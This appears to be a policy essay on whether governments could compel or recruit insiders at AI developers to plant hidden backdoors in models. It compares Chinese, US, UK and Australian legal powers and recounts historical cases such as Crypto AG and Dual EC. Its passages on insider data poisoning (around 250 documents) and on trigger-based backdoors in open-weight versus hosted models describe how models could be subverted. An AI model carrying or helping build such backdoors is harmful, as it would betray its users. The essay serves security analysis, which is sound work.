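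Two robotics firms, AgiBot and Fourier, gave away valuable datasets for training robots. Cory cites a report by the research organisation RAND that attributes the releases to state pressure to build shared infrastructure for the industry. Most of the recorded pressure on AI firms has been to stop them from doing something, but here the state got companies to act. The releases were public, though, and they served Chinese industry.

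The party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any workplace with at least three party members, and China's Company Law obliges companies to provide the conditions for its activities. In a private company, this organisation has no formal power to run the business, but through it the party has people inside who know the staff and can carry a message to management without a written order.

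ByteDance's experience in April 2018 shows how political pressure can affect a product. Regulators closed its joke-sharing app, and ByteDance still had other apps to lose. The company's founder, Zhang Yiming, then published an apology promising to strengthen party work, increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000 and build socialist core values into the company's technology.

### Pressure on individuals

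A large company can bear a fine more easily than its engineers can bear losing the freedom to travel. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that officials had told some founders, researchers and executives at private AI firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to seek approval before going abroad. According to the report's text in ThePrint, *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), the authorities choose people by their importance to the country, not only by their seniority or employer.

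By September the restrictions covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, who need approval even for short trips, according to another Bloomberg article cited by the Taiwanese site Newtalk. New national rules that took effect the same month allow the authorities to stop citizens from leaving the country for violating technology export rules and endangering China's "industrial or technological security". The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told AFP that such terms "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

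The stated purpose of these measures is to keep technology and talent in China. None of these reports describes an official granting a travel permit in exchange for a change to a model. Still, an engineer whose family needs permission to go on holiday has a strong reason to stay on good terms with officials.

Moving abroad may not free a company from the state's demands. The AI start-up Manus began in China, moved to Singapore and then sold itself to Meta for $2 billion. In April 2026 China's state planner ordered Meta to unwind the purchase. The *Financial Times* reported that the authorities, while investigating the deal, had barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China. According to *The Straits Times*, officials also investigated whether other AI start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws.

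Detention is the most severe form of this pressure. Bao Fan, the head of the investment bank China Renaissance, disappeared in February 2023, and the bank later said he was cooperating with an investigation. The best-known cases come from finance and property. The nearest well-documented equivalent in AI is the exit ban on the Manus founders. An officer asking an AI company for a favour may not need to mention detention, because its executives have read about Bao.

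### Having the power and using it

All these forms of leverage would remain if the National Intelligence Law were repealed. Together they make it likely that a Chinese developer would give in to a determined demand from state security. Beijing's treatment of open-weight models is a reason not to infer from this that it has made such a demand.

Webster writes that the state "certainly has the ability" to stop Chinese companies from publishing their weights, "whether through legal or other means". Since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, observers have repeatedly predicted that it would. It seemed about to do so in the summer of 2026, when the Ministry of Commerce led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the possible limits covered both closed and more open models.

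Chinese legal experts had already discussed such limits at a roundtable in May. Participants proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools and a security review for more advanced ones. Under their proposal, developers could not release the most sensitive models publicly, or could offer them only within China. *China weighs open-weight AI’s security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (2026) quotes Mark Witzke, a researcher on US-China technology policy, who thought Beijing might come to see advanced models as too dangerous to release, "especially in open form".

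The draft rules of 16 October were much milder. They would control exports of 23 AI technologies, including models and agents, but leave most AI technology freely exportable. Technology that is already public would be exempt, as would access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). ChinaTechNews reports in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) that open-source releases would get automatic licences.

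Exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately, before the rules were final. Within six days, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to a state-media account cited in Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) reports that an account linked to the state broadcaster said AI companies could keep commercialising "as usual".

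The state has still gained some control, because some developers must now deal with the commerce ministry before they send technology abroad, and officials could make an easy procedure strict at short notice. But a prediction that Beijing would stop open releases because it has the power to do so would so far have been wrong. Webster infers that officials did not regard the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

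The comparison with backdoors is limited because Moonshot published Kimi K3 openly, whereas a backdoor would be secret. If Beijing had ordered one in the model and nobody had found it, the public record would look the same as it does now. The open releases are therefore evidence of what officials value, but only indirect evidence of what they may have ordered in secret.

It is fairly clear that they value the benefits Webster lists: Chinese technology in workflows around the world, goodwill, possible customers for Chinese cloud services, and cheap competition for the American companies. Some Chinese writers hope for more. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* cites Zhang Huibin, a law professor, who argues that countries that accept China's open models will also "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them.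 If anyone discovered even one implant, China could lose much of this.

That is a good reason for the Chinese leadership to forbid implants, but a weaker reason for an intelligence agency not to want one, because the agency would get the intelligence while the commerce ministry and the companies would suffer most of the damage from a scandal. The likelihood of an implant therefore depends heavily on whether an agency could approach a developer without the leadership's approval, and outsiders know very little about that.

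### Why a company might resist

The companies have a commercial reason to refuse. Sharma, in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026), describes their business as giving the weights away and selling the products and services around them. Customers who suspected a backdoor would have little reason to buy. A company that had complied would have the same commercial reason to conceal the backdoor.

Developers also seem to make some decisions more for business than for political reasons. In 2026, Alibaba did not offer the most powerful version of its Qwen 3.6 series for download. Webster thinks this was probably to attract cloud customers. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba went back to releasing the weights of its top models and sought a share of the revenue of outside companies that host them. The state has supported open-weight models substantially, but its support is not the only cause of their success, as Meinhardt,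 Nong and colleagues write in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025).

Chinese developers also sometimes have difficult relations with regulators. In September 2026 the internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of China's leading developers, had passed users' queries to Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, according to a Gizmodo report summarised by the Ukrainian site InternetUA. If they had, they apparently did so without telling the regulator. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek tried, ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia's chips for training. A developer might likewise fail to build a technically difficult backdoor, even with the state's encouragement.

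Open refusals are rare, but there have been some outside intelligence work. In 2019 Tencent and Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, refused to give their customers' loan data to a credit-scoring company backed by the central bank, according to the *Financial Times*. Two years later, after regulators had halted Ant's share sale and begun to restructure the company, Ant began sharing consumer credit data with the central bank. The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York in June 2021 although the internet regulator had suggested a delay, the *Wall Street Journal* reported. The regulator fined Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) the following year.

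Chinese companies can evidently resist an ordinary regulator for months or years when enough money is at stake, though Ant and Didi both lost in the end. State security would be more frightening to resist. But the lack of recorded refusals to intelligence agencies does not show that every company complies, because if a company quietly talked an officer out of a request, neither would have any reason to publicise it.

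### Recruiting a single engineer

An intelligence service can also bypass the company's management and recruit one employee. It might offer money, appeal to the person's convictions or threaten to reveal a secret. This requires no statute and no leverage over the company, and any state can try it against any laboratory.

Intelligence services have recruited company employees in other industries. Saudi Arabia recruited two at Twitter, one of whom looked up the private details of thousands of accounts in 2015. In 2022, an American jury convicted the other, Ahmad Abouammo, of acting as a Saudi agent. Saudi Arabia had no legal power over Twitter, but the two employees gave it roughly what an access order would have produced.

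Intelligence services can also recruit people to tamper with systems, even where their government has no power to give orders. The Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported in January 2024 that Dutch intelligence had recruited an engineer, Erik van Sabben, who installed equipment carrying the Stuxnet sabotage program at Iran's Natanz nuclear site.

The most useful recruit at an AI laboratory would be someone who prepares training data or handles the finished weights. The recruit might need to add only a little data, since 250 poisoned documents have been found to be enough to plant a backdoor in some cases. But the recruit would have to hide the change from colleagues, who might review the data or notice odd results in testing. The recruit might also be unable to check that the backdoor works, or might change jobs before the next model. A company that cooperates with the state can provide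 computing time, repeated tests and a new backdoor in each release. Compelling the developer is therefore probably more reliable for a state that can do so, though more people would know about the backdoor.

Recruitment weakens any argument based on where the developer is located. China could plant a backdoor in an American model by recruiting someone at an American laboratory, so a customer who chooses an American model to avoid Chinese compulsion still faces that risk. American intelligence could also recruit someone at Alibaba, and would have a motive, since a great many Chinese organisations use Qwen.

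Location still affects how easily a state can recruit. In Hangzhou, a Chinese officer can approach an engineer without fear of arrest, and the engineer's family may need the state's permission to travel. If the company discovers the plot, state security can tell it to keep quiet. An engineer approached in San Francisco can go to the FBI.

Suppose the chance that China has recruited someone to plant a backdoor is 1 percent for an American model and 2 percent for a Chinese one, and that compulsion adds another 2 percentage points for the Chinese model. The risk of a Chinese backdoor is then 4 percent in the Chinese model, four times the risk in the American one. These figures are invented, and they leave out whatever the US government can demand of American laboratories. If recruitment is more likely at both companies and compulsion adds the same amount, the ratio falls. A security team that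 tests only Chinese models would miss a backdoor that someone recruited by China had planted in an American model.

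## What the United States and its allies can demand of developers

Chinese commentators often answer the compulsion argument by pointing to similar powers in the United States. In February 2019, Edward Lehman, managing director of the law firm Lehman, Lee & Xu, argued that Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law is no different from what the United States has, according to *U.S. shall stop accusing China's National Intelligence Law* (2019), a report by CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster's international channel. His examples, Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance and Facebook's handling of user data, both concern information. If he is also right about changes to products, a customer who replaces a Chinese model with an American one only changes which state can tamper with the model.

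The table lists the main powers that the United States, Britain and Australia have over technology companies.

| Power | Access order? | Alteration order? | Who reviews it | May the firm speak of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 (US) | Yes | Possibly, as "assistance" with collecting communications | A secret court approves yearly rules and hears objections from firms | No, except for totals in broad ranges |
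| National security letter (US) | Yes, for records but not content | No | No judge beforehand; a firm can go to court | Usually not, but it can contest the ban |
| All Writs Act (US) | Yes | Disputed | A judge issues the order | Yes, unless the judge seals the case |
| CALEA (US) | No; other laws supply the orders | Yes, but only for carriers and without dictating a design | The communications regulator and the courts | Yes; the duty is public |
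| Defense Production Act (US) | Limited | Disputed | Courts, afterwards | Yes, unless the work is classified |
| Supply-chain designation (US) | No | No, but it can punish a refusal | Courts, afterwards | Yes |
| Export controls (US) | No | No, but they can stop a release | Courts, to a very limited extent | Anthropic did in June 2026 |
| Technical capability notice (UK) | No; a separate warrant does that | Yes | A judicial commissioner beforehand, a tribunal afterwards | Not without a minister's permission |
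| Technical assistance notice (Australia) | Yes | Only what the firm can already do | No judge beforehand; limited court review | No |
| Technical capability notice (Australia) | No; it prepares for access | Yes, short of a "systemic weakness" | Two ministers; on request, a technical expert and a former judge | No |

### Surveillance orders in the United States

American intelligence agencies use section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to collect from American companies the calls, emails and other communications of foreigners abroad. They had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to an official estimate cited in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, approves the rules for this collection for a year at a time but does not approve individual targets.

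A company that receives a directive must supply "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary to accomplish the acquisition". "Assistance" is about as broad as the wording of China's Article 7, and an agency could argue that it includes technical changes. But the assistance must help collect communications. Making a chatbot copy a target's conversations to the government might qualify, but making a coding model write insecure programs would not, because that would not collect anything.

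In 2017 American intelligence officials told Senator Ron Wyden that they did not need approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court before asking a company to alter its encryption, ZDNet reported. They said they had not yet asked the court to compel such a change, but it is unclear whether any company has agreed to one without a court order.

A company can ask the court to set a directive aside. In 2007, Yahoo resisted similar directives issued under the law that preceded section 702, and lost. The public learned only in 2014 that the government had threatened Yahoo with fines of $250,000 a day.

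Congress widened the duty in 2024. It had applied to telephone carriers and to providers of services such as email and online storage. The surveillance courts had ruled that it did not cover one unnamed company. It now also covers any other service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for homes, hotels, restaurants and some other places. A company that runs a chatbot was probably already covered. The change may bring in the operators of the data centres where models run. A developer that only publishes weights is probably still not covered, because it has no access to the equipment of the people who download them.

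The 2024 law was due to expire in April 2026, and section 702 eventually lapsed on 12 June. Collection has continued because the court had approved new rules in March, and the law lets the agencies use them for the full year. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that the year ends on 17 March 2027. McDaniel (2026) explains in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that companies must still hand over material in the meantime, although some lawmakers worried that a company might refuse and go to court.

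*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, have pressed to renew the surveillance powers before the new Congress sits. Their opponents want agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected material for Americans' communications, but that reform would not protect foreigners.

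National security letters are narrower. The FBI uses them to obtain subscriber details and billing records from communications companies without a judge's prior approval. If the FBI certifies that disclosure could do harm, for instance to an investigation, it can forbid the recipient to mention the letter. The recipient can challenge both the letter and the ban in court. A letter does not cover the content of messages, so the FBI could not use one to read a user's conversations with a chatbot, let alone to change the model.

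### The order to Apple in 2016

The best-known American alteration order came in open court in February 2016, when Sheri Pym, a magistrate judge in California, ordered Apple to help the FBI open an iPhone used by one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino. The FBI wanted to try every possible passcode, but the phone imposed growing delays after wrong guesses and might erase its data after ten.

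Pym ordered Apple to write a version of the phone's software, without the delays or the erasure, that would let the FBI enter guesses electronically. Apple would have to sign it with its own cryptographic key, since the phone would reject software without that signature, and make it work only on that phone. Apple estimated that the job would take six to ten people between two and four weeks.

Pym relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". The Supreme Court had used it in 1977 to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. Apple replied that writing new software to defeat its own security was a far heavier burden than the telephone company had faced, that Congress had never granted such a power, and that forcing engineers to write code was compelled speech.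 The government answered that the software would affect only one phone and could stay on Apple's premises.

On 29 February another magistrate judge, James Orenstein in New York, refused a less demanding request. The phone in his case belonged to a drug suspect and ran older software, which Apple could bypass without writing anything new. Orenstein held that the Act does not let courts give the government a power that Congress has considered and declined to grant. His ruling did not bind the court in California.

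No higher court settled the matter. The day before the California hearing in March, the government asked for a delay. A week later it reported that an outside party had helped it get into the phone, and Pym withdrew her order. In New York someone supplied the passcode, and the government dropped that case too.

Even if Pym was right, her order gives little support for ordering a developer to plant a backdoor in an AI system. The police already had the phone and the consent of its owner, the attacker's employer. The Act also requires an order to assist a case already before a court. An agency that wanted a trigger in next year's model, for use against foreigners it had not yet identified, would have no such case.

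Apple and Orenstein both drew on the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994, in which Congress ordered companies to change their products. The Act requires telephone carriers, and now also broadband providers, to build networks that can carry out wiretaps. It does not let police dictate a specific design or make a carrier decrypt messages to which it holds no key. It also exempts "information services", and an AI developer would have a strong claim to that exemption. CALEA shows that a democracy can order companies to alter their products, though it does so through a public law.

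### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept government orders needed for national defence and to fill them ahead of others. Refusing on purpose can bring a fine and up to a year in prison. Officials have mostly used the act to obtain more of something a company already makes. The Commerce Department's rules generally let a company decline an order for an item it does not supply. A model retrained to obey different instructions might be such an item, but no court has decided whether it is.

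The question was nearly tested in February 2026. Anthropic had sold its model Claude to the Pentagon on terms that forbade its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted a contract permitting all lawful uses. On 24 February, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) points out that these threats contradict each other, since the second would treat Anthropic as essential to national security.

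Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency to make them comply" during the phase-out. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon issued a formal designation in early March, relying on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

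The Pentagon's justification was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that a "hostile party" would control the model, that the department could not see inside it, and that it might conceal "biases or backdoors". He was making the compulsion argument without a foreign state, reasoning that the model might contain something harmful because a hostile developer controlled it.

Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The statute before her concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or maliciously subvert a system. Anthropic had given undisputed evidence that it could not see, change or switch off a copy of Claude once the Pentagon had it. The weights do not change after delivery, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test any new version before it replaces the old one. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black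 box" model. Lin concluded that the Pentagon's remaining reason was a lack of trust, based largely on Anthropic's public criticism, and that punishing the company was unlawful retaliation for speech.

A month later the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority read that law to cover the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work, even without a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label*, 2026). He thought the Pentagon had reasonable grounds to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform national-security tasks, according to Huamani's *Federal court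 says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

Katsas answered the evidence that had persuaded Lin. Anthropic may be unable to access a delivered copy, but it shapes each new version by training, and the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is a fair technical point, and it applies to every developer. DeepSeek cannot access a copy of its weights on an American server either, but it decides what goes into the next release. The court accepted as grounds Anthropic's ability to shape new versions, combined with a known disagreement about how the military should use Claude. It did not find that anyone had hidden anything in the model, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions in the contract.

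Judge Karen Henderson, in dissent, thought "manipulate" had to mean something deceptive and subversive, like the other verbs in the statute. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". If she is right, the Pentagon can use a purchasing law to pressure companies over how they build their models. Although the Pentagon could not have forced Anthropic to retrain Claude under that law, it could make refusing very expensive for the company.

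Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Until a higher court intervenes, the Washington ruling leaves one designation in force, while the California ruling removes the other.

### Two models withdrawn in June

While both cases were pending, the government used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market. On 12 June 2026 it issued a directive suspending access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said it could be sure of complying only by switching both models off for every customer, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Two weeks later the government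 let some American companies use Mythos again, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June.

The directive matters to the compulsion argument because it shows the leverage officials have over developers, although it did not require access to anyone's data or a change in either model. Officials removed a leading company's best products within a day, without going to a judge, and Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the statute that American courts ordinarily use to review agencies. A developer that went through those 18 days might think carefully before refusing the next request. Beijing has so far done nothing as drastic to a leading model.

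Still, Anthropic could say publicly what the government had ordered and how the company was responding. Customers knew that they had lost access to the models and roughly why. For a change to a model to stay secret, the developer could not disclose the order and customers could not know about the change.

### Britain's notice to Apple

British law explicitly lets the government order a company to alter its systems. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain or build the ability to help carry out future warrants. The notice can require the operator to remove encryption it applied itself. The term "telecommunications operator" includes many online services, and the operator can be based abroad. A judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must first approve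 the notice. The operator may not disclose the notice's existence without the home secretary's permission.

*The Washington Post* reported in February 2025 that Britain had served Apple with a notice demanding access to users' data worldwide. The notice targeted Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to a user's iCloud backups and photos on the user's own devices, so that Apple cannot read them even under a court order. Apple withdrew the feature from Britain two weeks after the report and challenged the notice.

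The American government objected strongly to Britain's demand. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, expressed "grave concern", and Trump compared the demand to "something that you hear about with China" (Martin 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). In August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had backed down. The *Financial Times* then reported a second notice, apparently confined to users in Britain, and Apple went back to the tribunal to fight it (Constantin 2026, *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*).

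For almost two years British ministers would neither confirm nor deny any of this. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal rejected that position in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) and confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. The tribunal has not yet considered whether the notice is lawful. The parties hope for a hearing in the first half of 2027, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). Apple will argue that the Act does not let ministers regulate the security features a company offers, and that the notice interferes with privacy more than its purpose requires.

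The notice was an alteration order, although a government spokesperson said it "simply requires that they maintain the ability" to help investigators. Apple did not have that ability for users who had turned the feature on, so it would have had to redesign the product to regain access to their keys.

Apple limited the damage to users' trust by withdrawing the feature instead of secretly weakening it, and British customers can see in their settings that they do not have it. An AI company that received a notice could do much the same by withdrawing a model from Britain. But the law would also have let Apple comply secretly, and outsiders would not know which other companies have done so.

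British agencies can also get warrants to hack into equipment. Telecommunications operators must help carry out these warrants by taking any reasonably practicable steps an agency asks for, and they must keep those steps secret. An agency might use this power to make a hosted chatbot treat one suspect's account differently. Because the warrants exist to obtain information, they are a much better fit for a backdoor that leaks data than for one that produces faulty code.

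### Australia's "systemic weakness"

Australia has the most explicit law of the three. Its Assistance and Access Act of 2018 covers anyone who develops or supplies software for an online service with users in Australia, which could well include a foreign AI developer. Agencies can issue a technical assistance notice for help the company can already give. The attorney-general, with the communications minister's agreement, can issue a technical capability notice for help that requires building something new. A company that does not comply risks a penalty of about A$10 million or more, and disclosing information about a notice without authorisation can bring five years in prison.

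The kinds of help listed in the Act include installing software, modifying the characteristics of a service, substituting one service for another, and concealing that an agency has acted covertly. No published Chinese statute on intelligence or cybersecurity is as specific about altering a product and hiding the alteration.

The main limit is that no notice may require a company to build a "systemic weakness" or stop it from fixing one. The Act defines this as a weakness that affects a whole class of technology, but excludes one introduced selectively into a target technology connected with a particular person. When Parliament passed the law, technology companies complained that "a whole class of technology" was vague, and they feared that a tool built for one target would put others at risk.

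The distinction works fairly well for AI. Suppose an agency wants a backdoor in an open-weight model that activates when a prompt contains a suspect's name. Everyone who downloads the model would receive the backdoor, and anyone could type the name, so the weakness would very probably be systemic. If the suspect uses a chatbot on the company's servers, engineers could give an altered model to only that account, and the agency would have a good argument that this is selective. The ban therefore protects users of downloaded models more than users of hosted ones.

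### China's suspicions of American products

Chinese authorities have made the compulsion argument themselves. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the American chip designer Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in its AI chips. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors or kill switches.

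One of the lawmakers' proposals, the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May, would require exporters to ensure that advanced chips can report their location, so that officials can detect smuggling to China. In one respect this gave Beijing better evidence than Washington has about Chinese models, because members of Congress were openly asking for a product change aimed at Chinese users. But a bill does not bind companies unless it becomes law, and a tracking feature debated publicly in Congress would not be hidden. The regulator did not publish technical evidence that the chips Nvidia was selling contained any such feature.

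The summons may also have been partly for show. Foreign media took a commentary headed "How Can I Trust You, Nvidia?" for a formal rebuke from the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper. Colville reports in *_China_Chatbot_26* that David Bandurski, his director at the China Media Project, considered the commentary much less serious and thought it was meant to make a fuss. China wanted its companies to buy domestic chips, and suspicion of Nvidia helped persuade them.

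China's warnings about American AI models are vaguer. In June 2026 the Ministry of State Security warned developers that relay services, which resell access to models such as Claude that are not officially available in China, might store or sell users' data (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*). In September the minister, Chen Yixin, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He was concerned about what people could do with the models, but did not claim that anyone had used either against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Neither warning alleges that Washington had ordered a backdoor in a model.

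### How alike the systems are

Lehman's comparison is strongest for data about foreigners. American agencies can obtain a foreign customer's messages from an American company without a judge reviewing that customer's case, and the company must keep this secret. President Biden created a review body in 2022 that can hear complaints from Europeans and some others, but it does not tell them whether anyone spied on them. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in 2019 that China had not asked companies to install backdoors to collect data abroad and would not do so. That denial is as hard for outsiders to check as the American officials' answer to Wyden.

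Britain can order a company to remove its own encryption, and Australia can order one to modify a service and help hide the change. China's National Intelligence Law mentions neither power, so someone who knew only the statutes would expect hidden changes to be more common in Australian products than in Chinese ones.

The systems differ much more in what happens when a company refuses. Apple refused in 2016 and again in 2025, and Anthropic refused in 2026. Both companies kept operating while judges heard their objections. In the Washington case alone, 149 former judges, retired military officers and employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed or supported briefs, mostly on the company's side. In China, Yang found public refusals of intelligence requests only among firms that left the country. This comparison makes the United States look slightly better than it should, because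 the American disputes were public early on. Yahoo also challenged a secret order in court, but it lost, and its customers did not find out for years.

Many of the American safeguards have little to do with covert alteration. Yearly approval of surveillance rules, published statistics and warrants for searching Americans' messages all govern what agencies do with data. An American version of the Hangzhou request can show which safeguards would matter for a backdoor. In this version, an American intelligence officer asks a San Francisco laboratory to make its next coding model write flawed programs for a certain Chinese arms manufacturer.

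A U.S. officer who wanted a backdoor would struggle to find a statute that compels a company to plant one. Section 702 is for collecting communications, and the All Writs Act requires an existing case. The Defense Production Act is the best candidate, but the company could reply that it does not sell sabotaged software. It could refuse and, if the officer persisted, go to court. A Chinese company has similarly good arguments on paper, but no independent judge to hear them.

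The two countries differ less if the company is willing. Executive Order 12333, a standing presidential order on intelligence, lets agencies hire private companies without revealing who is paying, much as Article 12 of the Chinese law lets agencies entrust work to partners. The main American statute against hacking exempts lawfully authorised intelligence activity, so the company might have better legal protection than its Chinese counterpart, which would have to argue that its country's ban on malicious programs did not apply. No judge would hear about the arrangement, because courts act only when someone brings them a dispute.

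Some obstacles would remain even then. An operation to sabotage a foreign manufacturer would probably count as covert action, which the president must approve in writing and report to members of Congress from both parties. The engineers could complain to an inspector general or talk to a journalist. Those with security clearances would risk prosecution for talking, but Snowden took that risk and newspapers published what he leaked. An engineer in China would have no domestic newspaper to go to, and might need the state's permission to travel abroad to meet foreign journalists.

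Pressure on an unwilling company is also harder to keep secret in the United States. When the Pentagon punished Anthropic, Lin could examine the government's file and see that it contained little more than a four-page memo. If an agency punished a laboratory for refusing to plant a backdoor, it would need a pretext that could survive similar review, and the laboratory would have a strong incentive to reveal the real reason. This protection is weakest against export controls, because courts can do little about them.

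These safeguards help a foreign customer only indirectly. A ministry in Brazil that uses an American model has to rely on the company to refuse an order to plant a backdoor, on employees to leak the order, and on American reporters to investigate. The ministry usually cannot examine the model itself, because the leading American companies do not publish their weights and could serve one customer a different version. If it downloads a Chinese model instead, it has much less reason to expect that the developer could refuse such an order or that anyone would leak it. But it can keep the file, compare it with other people's copies and test it for as long as it likes.

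## When states have worked through vendors

The requests in Hangzhou and San Francisco are hypothetical, but states have put hidden weaknesses into real products, sometimes with the vendor's help. Most of the well-documented cases concern encryption, which intelligence agencies were trying to weaken long before language models existed.

| Case | The change | How the vendor became involved | Time until exposure | How it came out |
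|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG, from 1967 | Weak ciphers in machines for most foreign buyers | Payments, then secret ownership | 53 years, though the press came close in the 1990s | Journalists obtained internal CIA and German histories |
| RSA, from 2004 | A default random number generator that its designer could probably predict | A reported $10 million contract, perhaps with deception | 3 years to a public warning, 9 to strong evidence | Microsoft researchers, then Edward Snowden's documents |
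| Juniper, from 2008 | The same generator, with a constant of Juniper's own | A reported condition of Pentagon contracts | 7 years | Outside researchers examined the software after a breach |
| Juniper, 2012 | A different constant in that generator | None; intruders changed the code | 3 years | Juniper's own code review |
| GoldenSpy, 2020 | A backdoor program that came with Chinese tax software | Unknown | About two months after the first known use | A security firm examined a client's network |

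### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican. In February 2020, The Washington Post's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries* revealed that the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, had secretly owned it.

American intelligence had worked with the company's founder, Boris Hagelin, since 1951, when he agreed to sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved, in return for up to $700,000. American officials also considered asking him to tamper with the machines, but his friend William Friedman, a leading American codebreaker, thought that would be going too far. In the mid-1960s Hagelin needed outside help to move from gears to electronics, and the NSA designed the entire inner workings of his 1967 model. In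 1970 the CIA and the BND bought the company for about $5.75 million, using a Liechtenstein law firm to hide their ownership. Only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's involvement.

The machines disguised a message by combining it with a long stream of characters that looked random. In the rigged models, the stream repeated after a short interval, so NSA computers could find the pattern. This sometimes cut codebreaking from months to seconds. Crypto made at least two versions of each product, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for everyone else.

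The company's own engineers repeatedly endangered the operation. Peter Frutiger apparently fixed the weakness in Syria's machines on his own initiative. When the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages, the chief executive fired him. This angered the CIA, which would have preferred to keep him quiet on the payroll. Another engineer, Mengia Caflisch, designed an algorithm so strong that managers used it in only 50 machines, which they sold to banks. In 1979 the agencies recruited a Swedish mathematician, Kjell-Ove Widman, whose reputation discouraged further questions. They also required rigged algorithms to pass the usual statistical tests and to have flaws that, if found, could be "easily masked as implementation or human errors".

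Many customers kept buying despite their suspicions. After the Falklands War, Argentina thought its machines were compromised, but Widman flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an outdated speech scrambler. Iran arrested a Crypto salesman in 1992 and held him for nine months, although he knew nothing of the scheme. His story and later press investigations led at least half a dozen countries to cancel or suspend their contracts, but Iran soon started buying again.

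Andreas Linde, who bought Crypto's international business in 2018, told The Washington Post that he had dismissed the rumours partly because governments used the products and had presumably tested them. A company that chooses an open-weight model because thousands of others use it relies on similar reasoning.

### Dual_EC_DRBG, RSA and Juniper

Encryption software needs random numbers to make its keys, and anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys. Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, is a random number generator that the NSA designed and NIST, the American standards agency, adopted in 2006. It uses an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them together. Adding s copies of a point P gives the point sP. Much of modern cryptography relies on the difficulty of finding s from P and sP.

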